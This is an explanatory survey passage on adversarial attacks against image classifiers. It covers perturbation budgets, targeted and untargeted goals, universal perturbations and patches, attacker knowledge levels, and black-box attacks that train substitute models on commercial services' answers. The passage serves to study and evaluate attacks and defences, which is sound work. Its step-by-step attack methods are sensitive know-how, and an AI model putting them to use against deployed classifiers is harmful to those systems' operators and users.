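Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the budget part of the definition of a secure model. They begin with a set S of allowed perturbations, for example all those with an L∞ norm of at most ε, and call this the attack model. A network is robust if its loss stays low for every perturbation in S, whatever algorithm the attacker uses. Training such a network means solving a min-max problem:

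min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, L for the loss and E for the average over images x with correct labels y. The inner maximisation is a fixed-budget attack on one image. The outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to keep the average loss low even under the worst allowed perturbations.

For the inner problem they used projected gradient descent (PGD), which extends the fast gradient sign method to many small steps:

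xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The step size is α, and Π moves the result back into the allowed region. Under L∞, Π clips each pixel separately. If a pixel starts at 0.5 and ε is 0.1, three upward steps of 0.04 would take it to 0.62, and Π sets it back to 0.60. Biggio and colleagues had used the same step-and-project idea on PDF detectors in 2013.

Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network with ε = 0.3 and a CIFAR-10 network with ε = 8. The MNIST network labelled 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly and 89.3% under their strongest attack, which took 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. An ordinarily trained version dropped to 6.4% under the single-step fast gradient sign method. The CIFAR-10 network labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD.

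They also showed why a defence should be stated for a set of perturbations rather than for one attack algorithm. Networks trained on large single-step perturbations learned to handle those examples but had no robustness to PGD, although both attacks stayed within the same perturbation budget.

The definition requires protection against every allowed perturbation, but the experiments cannot prove it, because PGD may miss the worst one. To test this, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, but accepted that isolated, more harmful perturbations might exist. Their accuracy figures are therefore upper limits on the true accuracy within the budget.

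Accuracy also depended heavily on the budget used in training. When the researchers varied ε, the MNIST network was at least as accurate below 0.3 as at 0.3, but its accuracy fell sharply just above 0.3, so a result at ε = 0.3 gives no reason to expect similar accuracy at 0.4.

### How comparisons go wrong

The two budgets in Mądry's paper use different pixel scales. The MNIST budget of 0.3 applies to pixels between 0 and 1, while the CIFAR-10 budget of 8 applies to pixels between 0 and 255. On the 0-to-1 scale, the CIFAR-10 budget is about 0.031, so the MNIST attacker could change each pixel almost ten times as much as the CIFAR-10 attacker.

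A budget can also be so large that the task no longer makes sense. Mądry and colleagues mention a defence with a reported accuracy of 70% at ε = 0.7 on the 0–1 scale. An attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey. A classifier can label that grey image correctly only by luck, so the test that produced the 70% figure must have used a weak attack.

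Very small changes can be lost when an image is saved, because image files store whole numbers from 0 to 255. A change of 0.0015 on the 0–1 scale is about 0.4 of a step, so rounding removes it. Carlini and Wagner rounded their images before counting successes and repaired any that no longer fooled the network. They found that earlier work had mostly ignored rounding, which hardly matters at an ε of 0.1 but does matter for their much smaller changes.

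For colour images, L0 depends on how changes are counted. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values changes, while the saliency-map attack counts each changed value separately, so a pixel with all three values changed can count as one or three.

Mistakes about norms appear in the research literature too. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) describes the fast gradient sign method as effectively minimising Euclidean (L2) distance. The method works within an L∞ limit and normally changes every pixel by the full ε, which produces the largest L2 distance that the limit allows. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) avoids this confusion by putting "L∞" in the heading of its description of the method.

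The choice of norm can also exaggerate the difference between two attacks. On one MNIST network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported a relative L2 distortion of 0.20 for DeepFool and 1.0 for the fast gradient sign method, a factor of five. Measured by L∞, for which the fast gradient sign method was designed, the figures were 0.10 and 0.26. Part of the remaining gap arises because DeepFool searched for the smallest perturbation for each image, while the fast gradient sign method used one ε for all images, just large enough to fool the network on 90% of them.

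Protection under one norm carries over only partly to another. Any perturbation with an L2 norm of at most 0.3 also has an L∞ norm of at most 0.3, so a network that is safe against all L∞ changes of up to 0.3 is also safe against L2 changes of up to 0.3. On a 784-pixel image, that L∞ limit allows some L2 changes as large as 8.4, but safety within the limit does not guarantee safety against all L2 changes of that size. Turning one pixel from black to white is an L2 change of 1.0, yet it exceeds the L∞ limit. Mądry and colleagues reported good accuracy on MNIST against L2 changes of up to 4.5, but they measured this with PGD, and it does not follow from the L∞ result.

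An average distance is not a safe limit for every image, because some images can be misclassified with a smaller change. Carlini and Wagner report an average L∞ distance of 0.16 on MNIST when the attacker must produce a randomly chosen wrong label. An attacker who takes the easiest wrong label needs only 0.13 on average.

An attack can even achieve a lower average distance by failing more often. When Carlini and Wagner compared their seven penalty functions on the hardest wrong labels, they averaged the distance over successful attacks only. One function's average was less than half that of the function they judged most effective, but it succeeded on only 18% of the images, against 100% for the other.

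## Stating which error the attacker wants

A budget limits how far an attacker may change an input, but it doesn't determine which wrong labels count as success. A spammer facing a two-label filter has only one wrong label to aim for. When a classifier sorts images into ten digits or a thousand kinds of object, an attacker may want any mistake or one particular mistake, and the particular mistake can be much harder to cause.

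In the four-pixel classifier, the grey image (every pixel at 0.5) scores 0 for A, −1 for B and −1.2 for C. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. With an L∞ budget of 0.2, it succeeds by raising all four pixels until C has the highest score. An attack targeted at B fails with the same budget, because B's score depends only on the first pixel and cannot rise above −0.2.

With a budget of 0.3, the attacker can reach B, but only by leaving the other pixels mostly unchanged. Raising all four to 0.8 would give B a score of 0.2 and C 1.2. The attacker's goal thus affects both which perturbation to use and whether the attack can work.

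### From four goals to two

In 2015 Papernot and colleagues distinguished four goals:

1. Confidence reduction makes the network less sure of its answer.
2. Misclassification changes the label to any other label.
3. Targeted misclassification produces an input that receives a chosen label, for example a set of speckles that the network reads as a digit.
4. Source/target misclassification gives a chosen label to a specific existing input, for example by adding a few speckles to one digit so that the network reads it as another.

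Raising every pixel of the grey image by 0.1 achieves only the first goal. The label is still A, but its margin over the second-ranked label falls from 1.0 to 0.4.

Papernot and colleagues treat all four as attacks on the integrity of the classifier's output. Barreno and colleagues had used "integrity attack" to mean getting a harmful input past a detector. The newer usage does not require a harmful class, so it also applies to classifiers of digits or animals.

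By 2016 Carlini and Wagner were using only two categories, targeted and untargeted. Their targeted adversarial example starts from a valid input and stays close to it, so it falls under source/target misclassification on Papernot's list. Papernot's targeted misclassification is a different category despite the similar name, because it needs no starting image.

Confidence reduction probably dropped out because most experiments count changed labels, so an attack that only lowers confidence is recorded as a failure. It can still matter in practice, as when the focused attack on SpamBayes moved legitimate mail from "ham" to "unsure". Some surveys kept the longer list. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018), for example, repeats the four goals, orders them by increasing complexity and applies them to poisoning as well as evasion.

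### Two meanings of "targeted"

Barreno and colleagues had used "targeted" since 2006 for attacks on particular inputs. In the deep-network papers, the word came to describe attacks that aim for a particular wrong label, so an attack can be targeted in one sense but not the other.

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) mention in *Adversarial Patch* an earlier attack on face recognition that used glasses made to fit one attacker's face. The glasses could make the software identify the wearer as a chosen person, so the attack is targeted in both Barreno's sense and Carlini and Wagner's. If the wearer only wants to avoid recognition, the software can return any other name. The attack is then untargeted for Carlini and Wagner, but still targeted for Barreno because only pictures of the wearer matter.

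*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) introduced a separate term, error specificity, because "misclassified" is ambiguous when there are several wrong labels. Attack specificity describes which inputs the attacker wants misclassified, and error specificity describes which wrong labels the attacker will accept. *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?* (2017), a study of the iCub robot, applied the same distinction to evasion and did not call an attack "targeted" merely because it aimed for a chosen label. Biggio and Roli then included both properties in their general scheme.

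| | Error-generic: any wrong label | Error-specific: one chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| **Targeted: particular inputs** | Glasses that prevent recognition of the wearer | Glasses that make the wearer pass for a chosen person |
| **Indiscriminate: any inputs** | A change that makes a classifier mislabel most photographs | A sticker that makes it label any scene "toaster" |

With two labels the columns are the same, which is why the older scheme could do without error specificity.

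The algorithm and success rate in an experiment on deep networks often don't show the attack's specificity, meaning which inputs the attacker cares about. Papernot and colleagues ran their saliency-map attack on thousands of digits to measure how well it works, but a real attacker could use the same algorithm to alter a single digit.

The confusion persists in *Divided We Fall* (2025), a paper on defending against evasion. It calls an attack targeted if it aims to degrade performance on specific inputs, and uses "untargeted" and "indiscriminate" as synonyms for an attack that seeks any misclassification. An attack that makes a classifier label every scene a "toaster" fits neither definition, because it applies to all inputs and seeks one particular label. Anyone reusing a paper's classification therefore has to check its definitions first.

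### Which wrong label the researchers chose

Some wrong labels are easier to reach than others, so researchers who test targeted attacks also have to state how they chose the label. Carlini and Wagner report three cases. For the average case, they pick a wrong label at random. For the other two, they attack every wrong label and report the easiest as the best case and the hardest as the worst case.

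For the same classifier, the grey image and an L∞ budget of 0.2, the success rate is 100% in the best case (target C), 0% in the worst case (target B), and 50% on average if the attacker chooses between B and C at random.

Carlini and Wagner found equally large differences when they tested the fast gradient sign method on real networks:

| Images | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
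| MNIST | 100% | 42% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99% | 51% | 1% |
| ImageNet | 100% | 2% | 0% |

So a paper could report almost any success rate for this method through its choice of target labels. A larger perturbation budget would not have raised the rates, because Carlini and Wagner searched for any perturbation size that worked. The rates were low mostly because the method takes a single step. With many small steps, the rates on ImageNet were 100%, 99% and 98%.

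For the ImageNet row, Carlini and Wagner saved time by trying only 100 randomly chosen labels out of 1,000, which can miss both the easiest and the hardest. Their results table also heads the outer columns "untargeted" and "least likely", but the label a network rates least likely is not necessarily the hardest to reach.

Even when an attack always succeeds, the choice of target label affects how much the image has to change. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack on ImageNet had to change 48 pixels on average in the best case and 5,200 in the worst. The starting label matters too. Papernot and colleagues found that the digits 0, 2 and 8 were hard to turn into other digits, while 1, 7 and 9 were easy. They also found that 1 and 7 were hard to reach as target labels, while 0, 8 and 9 were easy.

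They measured the hardness of each pair of source label s and target label t as

H(s, t) = ∫ ε(s, t, τ) dτ,

where ε is the average share of pixels changed when the attack's success rate is τ. In practice, they ran the attack with nine limits on the share of pixels it could change, from 0.3% to 38.3%, and estimated the area under the resulting curve. An average over all pairs of digits hides these differences.

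Every successful targeted attack also counts as a successful untargeted attack, so Carlini and Wagner call untargeted attacks strictly less powerful. For a defence, resisting untargeted attacks is the stronger result, because a network that resists every untargeted attack within a budget also resists every targeted one. Resistance to attacks aimed at one label, such as B in the four-pixel example, is little evidence that the network resists attacks aimed at other labels.

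An untargeted attack may also succeed without doing much harm. ImageNet has separate classes for many dog breeds, so the attack might only change the label from one kind of spaniel to another. Errors on unaltered images can inflate the result further. If a classifier is only 80% accurate, the best-case attack needs no change for the other 20% of images. Carlini and Wagner avoided this on ImageNet by testing only images the network had labelled correctly.

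### One perturbation for many images

In the attacks described so far, the attacker usually computes a new perturbation for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single perturbation v that changes the labels of most images:

‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ and P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here k(x) is the network's label for image x, ξ is the budget, and 1 − δ is the share of images whose label v should change.

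The algorithm starts with a perturbation v = 0 and goes through a set of images one by one. If adding v leaves an image's label unchanged, the algorithm uses DeepFool to find the smallest further change that alters the label, and adds it to v. If v then exceeds the size limit, the algorithm replaces it with the nearest allowed perturbation. It repeats these passes until v changes the labels of the desired share of images.

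The four-pixel classifier gives a second image, with pixels at (0.3, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6), scores of 0 for A, −1.8 for B and −1.0 for C, so it labels the image A. Adding 0.16 to every pixel changes the label of both this image and the grey one to C. Adding 0.26 to the first pixel alone changes the grey image's label to B but leaves the second image's label at A.

The order in which the algorithm visits the images can affect the result. Suppose it starts with the grey image and measures changes by L2. The nearest wrong label is B, so it raises the first pixel by 0.25. The second image is still labelled A, and its nearest wrong label is now C, so the algorithm adds 0.0625 to every pixel. The final perturbation is (0.3125, 0.0625, 0.0625, 0.0625), with an L2 norm of 0.33. A tiny further increase changes the grey image's label to B and the second image's label to C.

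If the algorithm starts with the second image, it first adds 0.125 to every pixel, then another 0.025 for the grey image. This perturbation has a smaller L2 norm, 0.30, and causes both images to be classified as C. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues likewise obtained different perturbations for GoogLeNet by shuffling the images. Their algorithm looks for a perturbation within the budget, not the smallest one that works.

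"Universal Adversarial Perturbations" computed perturbations for six networks from 10,000 ImageNet training images and tested them on 50,000 other images. With an L∞ budget of 10 on the 0–255 pixel scale, the perturbations changed from 77.8% of labels on VGG-19 to 93.7% on VGG-F. On GoogLeNet, a perturbation computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still changed more than 30% of labels.

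"Universal" therefore means that the attacker uses the same perturbation on every image, not that it works on every image, since more than a fifth of images kept their labels on VGG-19. The published rates also count changed labels rather than errors, so an image counts as fooled even if the perturbation corrects the network's original mistake.

The perturbations also worked on networks they were not designed for. The one made for VGG-19 changed between 53.6% and 73.5% of labels on the other five networks, and the lowest rate for any pair of networks was 39.2%. Training VGG-F further on perturbed images gave limited protection. A new universal perturbation still changed 76.2% of the network's labels, down from 93.7%.

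On GoogLeNet, most altered images received one of a few "dominant" labels, which the researchers had not chosen. They suggest that these labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images. An error-generic attack can therefore produce the same wrong label repeatedly, so a repeated label doesn't by itself show that the attacker wanted that error.

### The adversarial patch

Brown and colleagues made a universal attack that does aim for a chosen label. Instead of changing the whole image slightly, they replace part of it with a conspicuous patch. They look for the patch p that maximises

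E[ log Pr( ŷ | A(p, x, l, t) ) ],

where ŷ is the chosen label and A places the patch on image x at location l after a transformation t, such as rotation or scaling. The average runs over many images, locations and transformations, so the patch has to work without being fitted to a particular scene.

In one demonstration, a network labelled a photograph of a table "banana" with 97% confidence. After the researchers put a printed patch on the table, the network labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. In test images, a picture of a real toaster was much less effective than the patches.

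A patch's success rate depends on how much of the image it covers, so the rate should be reported with the patch's size. Brown and colleagues tested each size on 400 images, placing the patch at random locations. They note that a patch has to be much larger than the change needed for an untargeted attack on one known image. In earlier work on small CIFAR-10 images, changing a single pixel was enough to fool a network on most of them.

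The patch is error-specific, and it is indiscriminate if the attacker wants it to work on any scene. Neither term indicates that the attacker can reuse the patch. Both terms would also apply if the attacker made a separate perturbation for every photograph to get each one classified as a "toaster", so a classification has to record separately whether one perturbation works on many inputs.

With later patches, the attacker can choose both which inputs to affect and which labels they receive. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022), a benchmark for patch attacks, describes DT-Patch, which redirects only certain classes to chosen labels and is meant to leave the others unaffected. The term "targeted", as used for deep networks, describes only the choice of labels.

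### Images with no correct label

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced images that look like noise or abstract patterns but that a network labels with high confidence. In their main method, an evolutionary algorithm keeps the highest-scoring image for each label. It repeatedly picks one of these images, changes it at random and has the network score it. If the new image scores higher than the current best for any label, it replaces that image.

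On MNIST, this produced unrecognisable images that the network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, the median confidence was 88.11% when the algorithm built images with regular patterns, such as repetition and symmetry, and 21.59% when it changed each pixel independently. Even with independent pixels, 45 classes had an image with at least 99% confidence.

These fooling images fit neither of the two main categories well. An untargeted attack moves an input away from its correct label, but none of the labels the network can give is correct for a fooling image. A targeted attack, as Carlini and Wagner define it, must stay close to a valid input, and a fooling image has no such input. Papernot and colleagues could place fooling images under targeted misclassification because that goal requires only a chosen label. Merging it with source/target misclassification removed that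 option. A norm bound doesn't help either, since there is no original image to measure the change from.

Nguyen and colleagues call the errors false positives. They tried retraining the networks with an extra label for fooling images. After they retrained the ImageNet network, its median confidence in newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. On MNIST, even after fifteen rounds of retraining, the algorithm still found new images that the network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. The extra label gives a fooling image a correct answer, so calling it a digit is then an ordinary misclassification.

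## Stating what the attacker knows about the model

An attacker needs a model's parameters to compute its gradient, and outsiders rarely have them for a spam filter or a commercial image service. Experiments between 2013 and 2016 showed that attackers can often do without them by building a similar model and making adversarial examples for that one. An adversarial example transfers if it also fools a model it wasn't made for. Anyone classifying an attack therefore has to record what the attacker knew about the target and what the attacker had to guess.

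### Four things an attacker can know

Biggio and Roli describe the attacker's knowledge with four items:

- D = the training data
- X = the features, meaning the properties of an input that the classifier uses
- f = the learning algorithm, including the function it minimises during training
- w = the trained parameters

A hat over a letter means that the attacker has only an estimate or a stand-in.

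| Level of knowledge | Common name | What the attacker has |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | White-box | D, X, f, w |
| Limited, with surrogate data | Grey-box | D̂, X, f, ŵ |
| Limited, with a surrogate learner | Grey-box | D̂, X, f̂, ŵ |
| Zero | Black-box | D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ |

An attacker with limited knowledge collects data similar to the target's training data, sometimes gets the target to label it, and trains a substitute (or surrogate) model on it. If the attacker doesn't know the target's learning algorithm, the substitute may be a different kind of model. Biggio and Roli also use the surrogate-learner category for an attacker who knows the algorithm but finds attacks against it too hard to compute directly.

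An attacker with perfect knowledge of the four-pixel classifier has the formulas for all three scores. An attacker with limited knowledge might know that the classifier adds up weighted pixel values but would have to estimate the weights from labelled pictures.

Assuming that the attacker knows everything about the model is useful for testing the worst case, and it is sometimes realistic. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey of attacks and defences, points out that companies put compressed models on smartphones, where an attacker may be able to reverse-engineer them.

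Biggio and Roli object that "zero knowledge" is never really zero. Someone attacking an animal classifier knows that its training data are pictures of animals and its inputs are pixels. The attacker also needs some idea of which changes can affect the output. For example, some malware detectors run a program and monitor its behaviour. Adding code that never runs has no effect on such a detector, so the attacker must at least find out whether the detector examines the file or its behaviour. The objection is right, and the last row already reflects it, because the hats there stand for the attacker's guesses.

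### The first evidence of transfer

Biggio and Roli credit the first demonstration of transfer between learning algorithms to the 2013 attack on PDF detectors, which worked almost as well with gradients from a substitute model as with the target's own. In their 2016 survey, Papernot and colleagues instead credit Szegedy's group, which also tested transfer between neural networks in 2013.

Szegedy and colleagues altered MNIST training digits until one model misclassified all of them, then tested other models on the altered digits. Examples made for a network with two layers of 200 units caused a 20.3% error rate on a network with two layers of 100 units. Examples made for the smaller network caused a 6.6% error rate on the larger one. Neither network made any errors on the unaltered training digits, or on digits with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1.

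A high error rate on transferred examples may not indicate substantial transfer between linear models, because those models make many mistakes anyway. The linear model with the strongest weight penalty mislabelled 22.7% of the examples made for the model with the weakest penalty, but it also mislabelled 21.2% of the unaltered training digits.

These models had all learned from the same images, so shared training data might have explained the transfer. Szegedy and colleagues therefore split the 60,000 training images in half and trained three networks, called P, Q and R here. P and Q learned from one half and R from the other. P and R had two layers of 100 units, while Q had layers of 123 and 456 units. The researchers made adversarial examples from test digits, first with the smallest change they could find and then with that change enlarged to a distortion of 0.1.

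| Examples made for | Tested on | Difference between the networks | Errors, smallest change (about 0.06) | Errors, enlarged change (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Q | Layer sizes | 26.2% | 98% |
| Q | P | Layer sizes | 6.25% | 96% |
| P | R | Training images | 5.9% | 43% |
| R | P | Training images | 8.2% | 27% |

Random noise of either size caused error rates of 2.2% to 2.8%, hardly higher than the networks' error rates on unaltered digits. Transfer therefore does not require shared training data, but once the researchers enlarged the changes, it was much stronger between networks that shared data. Three small networks are too few to show how general this is.

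### Why barely sufficient changes transfer poorly

Two models that do the same task place the boundaries between labels in slightly different positions. Suppose that the four-pixel classifier is the attacker's substitute, and that the target differs only in its score for B:

- Substitute: B = 4·x1 − 3
- Target: B = 3·x1 + x2 − 3

Both models give the grey image a B score of −1 and label it A. Adding 0.26 to the first pixel raises the substitute's B score to 0.04, so the substitute now labels the image B. The target's B score rises only to −0.22, so the target still labels it A. Adding 0.35 instead raises the substitute's score to 0.40 and the target's to 0.05, and both models label the image B.

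Transfer can also be easier in one direction than the other. The smallest L2 change that makes the target output B adds just over 0.3 to the first pixel and 0.1 to the second. The same change gives B a score of about 0.2 on the substitute, so an attacker who had started from the target's formula would have fooled both models with this change.

Minimum-distance attacks are less suited to transfer than fixed-budget attacks because they stop just past the substitute model's decision boundary, while fixed-budget attacks go further. A low transfer rate for minimal changes is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe from an attacker with a larger budget.

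### Training a substitute on the target's answers

Szegedy's test assumed an attacker with tens of thousands of labelled images. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, removed that requirement by having the target label images that the attacker generates. The attacker sees only the target's final label for each image, not its scores. The attack has five steps:

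1. Collect a small set of typical inputs, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Send them to the target and record its labels.
3. Train a substitute network on these inputs and labels.
4. Generate new inputs from the existing ones, and repeat steps 2 to 4 several times.
5. Make adversarial examples for the substitute and send them to the target.

In step 4, the attacker creates a new input from each existing input x:

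x_new = x + λ·sign(∇F_l(x)),

where l is the label the target gave x, F_l is the substitute's output for that label, and λ is the step size, usually 0.1. The new inputs lie in directions in which the substitute's output changes quickly, where the target's answers help most in locating its boundaries. Papernot and colleagues also tried choosing inputs with random noise, but the resulting substitutes failed to learn, probably because the noise did not resemble digits. Each round doubles the set, so 100 starting images grow to 6,400 after six rounds.

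"Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning" tested adversarial examples made on a substitute network, which was trained on the target's labels. The target was a digit classifier with 94.97% accuracy, hosted by MetaMind, an online service that trained a network on data the user uploaded and then returned only labels. One substitute started from 150 MNIST test digits and reached 81.20% accuracy. Another started from 100 digits that the researchers had drawn with a laptop trackpad and reached 67.00%. With the fast gradient sign method and an ε of 0.3, the target misclassified 84.24% of the first substitute's examples and 78.72% of the second's. The attack therefore worked without images from the target's own data set, even when the substitute was fairly inaccurate.

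The researchers repeated the attack on digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, using logistic regression, a linear classifier, as the substitute. After 800 queries to each, Amazon's classifier mislabeled 96.19% of the adversarial examples and Google's mislabeled 88.94%.

These results are weaker evidence about commercial products than the company names suggest, because Papernot and colleagues had trained the target models themselves by uploading MNIST to services that built a classifier automatically. They did not know which algorithm or parameters the services used, but they did know the training data, though the attack did not use it. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) distinguishes between two Google services. Papernot's group attacked the Prediction API, which users train on their own data, while the later paper attacks the Cloud Vision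 API, which Google trained on large amounts of its own data.

Interpreting the success rates also requires knowing the perturbation size. On a digit classifier that Papernot and colleagues trained locally, the transfer rate was 22.35% at ε = 0.25 and 85.22% at ε = 0.5. But a perturbation of 0.5 is large enough to turn any digit uniform grey, so the second rate is weak evidence of how well small changes transfer.

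Papernot and colleagues concluded that the substitute's architecture has a limited effect, but their transfer rates for nine architectures ranged from 43.48% to 75.74% at ε = 0.4, which suggests a larger one. Removing all the convolutional layers, which detect the same small patterns in every part of an image, reduced transfer the most. In a test on traffic signs, a substitute's accuracy was a poor guide to how well its examples transferred. Examples from a substitute with 60.12% accuracy did as well as or better than those from two substitutes with 71.42%.

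The attacker needs queries only to train the substitute model, and can then make any number of adversarial examples without querying the target again. Other attacks use no substitute and search for each example only by querying the target.

### Transfer between different kinds of model

*Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) tested whether the substitute has to be the same kind of model as the target. It used neural networks, logistic regression, linear SVMs, decision trees (which classify an input through a series of simple tests) and nearest-neighbour classifiers (which compare it with stored examples).

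They first trained five models of each kind on separate sets of 10,000 MNIST digits. More than 94% of adversarial examples transferred between any two logistic regression models, and at least 49% between neural networks. The other three kinds of model were more resistant.

They then compared different kinds of model, all trained on the full set of 50,000 digits. An SVM misclassified 91.43% of the examples made for logistic regression, and a decision tree misclassified 87.42%. Neural networks were the hardest targets, with error rates between 0.82% and 38.27% depending on which other kind of model the examples were made for. Up to 44.14% of examples still caused errors when five models were combined by majority vote. The examples made for decision trees changed the digits far less than the others, so their transfer rates are not comparable with the rest.

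The results for logistic regression help to explain the high success rate on Amazon. After 800 queries, a neural network substitute achieved a success rate of 87.44% there, compared with 96.19% for a logistic regression substitute. Papernot and colleagues learned only when analysing the results that Amazon's service also used logistic regression, so their better substitute happened to match the target.

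Copying a target through its labels did not work for every pair of substitute and target either. An SVM substitute agreed with an SVM target on 79.80% of test digits, but with a neural network on only 11.98%, about the same as random guessing among ten digits. Neural network substitutes matched a decision tree on 48.62% to 62.75% of digits, depending on how the researchers generated the queries. The paper's claim that existing methods are vulnerable "regardless of their structure" is therefore stronger than its evidence, although an attacker can pick a substitute that works.

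Papernot and colleagues also reduced the number of queries the attacker needs. Because each round doubles the training set, ten rounds starting from 100 images would take 102,400 queries. If the attacker stops doubling after three rounds and adds 400 randomly selected new inputs in each of the other seven, the total is 100 × 2³ + 400 × 7 = 3,600. Substitutes trained this way agreed with their targets slightly less often than those trained with a similar method that didn't limit new inputs.

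### A chosen label transfers less often

The rates so far count any wrong label as success. Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, found that a particular wrong label chosen by the attacker transfers far less often. The 2016 survey by Papernot and colleagues likewise concluded that controlling which wrong label the model gives is harder in black-box attacks.

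The two four-pixel models show how an attack can transfer without producing the attacker's chosen label. Suppose the attacker wants the label B and changes the grey image to (0.85, 0.63, 0.63, 0.63). The substitute gives B a score of 0.40 and C a score of 0.28, so it classifies the image as B. The target gives C the same 0.28 but scores B at only 0.18, so it classifies the image as C, which counts as a success for an untargeted attack but a failure for a targeted one.

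Papernot and colleagues' attack on MetaMind was untargeted. As they raised ε, the model labelled more and more of the altered digits as 4 or 8, but they hadn't chosen those labels. Reports of a transfer rate should therefore always state the attacker's goal, because a high untargeted rate doesn't show that the attacker could make a face-recognition system accept one person as another.

### What "black-box" covers

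The term "black-box" alone is a vague description of what an attacker knows. The 2016 survey by Papernot and colleagues uses "white-box" and "black-box" inconsistently. In one passage, a white-box attacker has some information about the model or its original training data, which can be as little as a summary of that data. But the survey's table of attacks lists some as black-box even though the attacker has access to the training data, so the same attacker could go in either category. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* uses a stricter definition, under which the attacker knows nothing about the model's internals, how its developers trained it or which data they used.

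Mądry and colleagues used "black-box" more loosely in 2017, for three kinds of attack on their defended networks. The attacker made adversarial examples for an independently trained copy of the defended network, for the same architecture trained only on unaltered images, or for a different architecture. *SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024), a survey of what attackers know, lists the training data and the original training procedure among the information used in all three. The attack on MetaMind used neither, so robustness to Mądry's attacks is little evidence of robustness to an attack like that one, or the reverse.

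Fenaux and Kerschbaum replace the labels "white-box" and "black-box" with a description of what the attacker knows in four categories:

- **Model:** the parameters, the exact architecture, a list of possible architectures, or the model's scores or labels for inputs of the attacker's choice.
- **Data:** the training data, other data from the same distribution, or data from elsewhere.
- **Training:** the full training procedure, or facts about it such as the loss function.
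- **Defence:** which defence is in place, and with what settings.

Within a category, one piece of information ranks above another if the attacker can efficiently work out the second from the first. Parameters rank above scores because anyone who has the parameters can run the model to get the scores. Scores rank above labels because the label is the class with the highest score. An exact architecture ranks above a list of possible architectures that includes it.

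Some items of knowledge can't be ranked against each other. Knowing the model's architecture doesn't reveal its scores, or vice versa. Similarly, one attacker may have the training data but be unable to query the target, while another can query it but has no data. A single scale from white-box to black-box would have to rank one attacker above the other, whereas this framework can leave them unranked.

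### What later attacks gained from extra knowledge

Fenaux and Kerschbaum used these categories to compare attacks published from 2022 onwards. They collected 83 papers and narrowed them to 20. The table gives average error rates on networks without defences, for attacks in which any wrong label counts as success.

| What the attacker had | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, sometimes with data | 95.6–100% | 99.96% |
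| Scores for chosen inputs | 98.5% | 100% |
| Labels for chosen inputs | 99.5% | – |
| Training data and training information, no access to the target | 72.4–93.5% | 92.6% |
| Other data and the training procedure, no access to the target | – | 47.2% |

Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude that transfer attacks may be easier than researchers had thought if the attacker knows the training data and something about the training procedure. They found that most of the transfer attacks they studied used the target's training procedure to build a substitute, but the papers did not state this assumption. Leaving it out makes the attacker seem to know much less than was assumed in the experiment.

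The table does not isolate the value of each piece of information, because the attacks also differ in algorithm, perturbation budget and norm. The 47.2% comes from a single custom network. Fenaux and Kerschbaum set aside one other ImageNet attack, which had a rate of 19.1% on one network, and their tables are inconsistent about which data it used.

The percentages also include images that the networks would have misclassified without any attack (about a quarter of all images on ImageNet). Fenaux and Kerschbaum therefore propose a score of e² − b², where e is the error rate under attack and b is the rate on unaltered images, so an attack that adds no errors scores zero. If an attack raises errors from 20% to 60%, the score is 0.36 − 0.04 = 0.32.

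The evidence for defended networks is weaker. On CIFAR-10, one transfer attack caused 42.5% errors on average across five networks, although Fenaux and Kerschbaum misprint the average as 47.5%. They call its score very similar to those of white-box attacks, two of which averaged about 42%, but those attacks faced different networks. Four of the five networks in the transfer test used the same defence, and their error rates ranged from 41.4% to 52.2%. On the fifth, trained with Mądry's method, errors rose only from 12.9% to 21.6%. When a transfer attack beats a white-box attack on the same network with the same budget, the white-box attack was usually weak or the defence had distorted the gradients it relied on.

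## Stating which answers the attacker can collect

Papernot's group trained a substitute on the target model's answers to queries. By 2017 other researchers were using the answers to search for adversarial examples on the target itself, which usually takes far more queries. The number depends largely on whether the model returns numerical scores or only a label, so a description of a black-box attack should state both the type of answer and the number of queries.

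### Brendel's four classes

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, sorted attacks by the information they use and named a simple defence against three of the four classes:

| Class | What the attack uses | Simple defence |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | The model's gradient | Hide the gradient |
| Score-based | The model's numerical scores | Add randomness to the model |
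| Transfer-based | Training data for a substitute model | Train on adversarial examples made for other models |
| Decision-based | Only the model's final answer, such as a label | None named |

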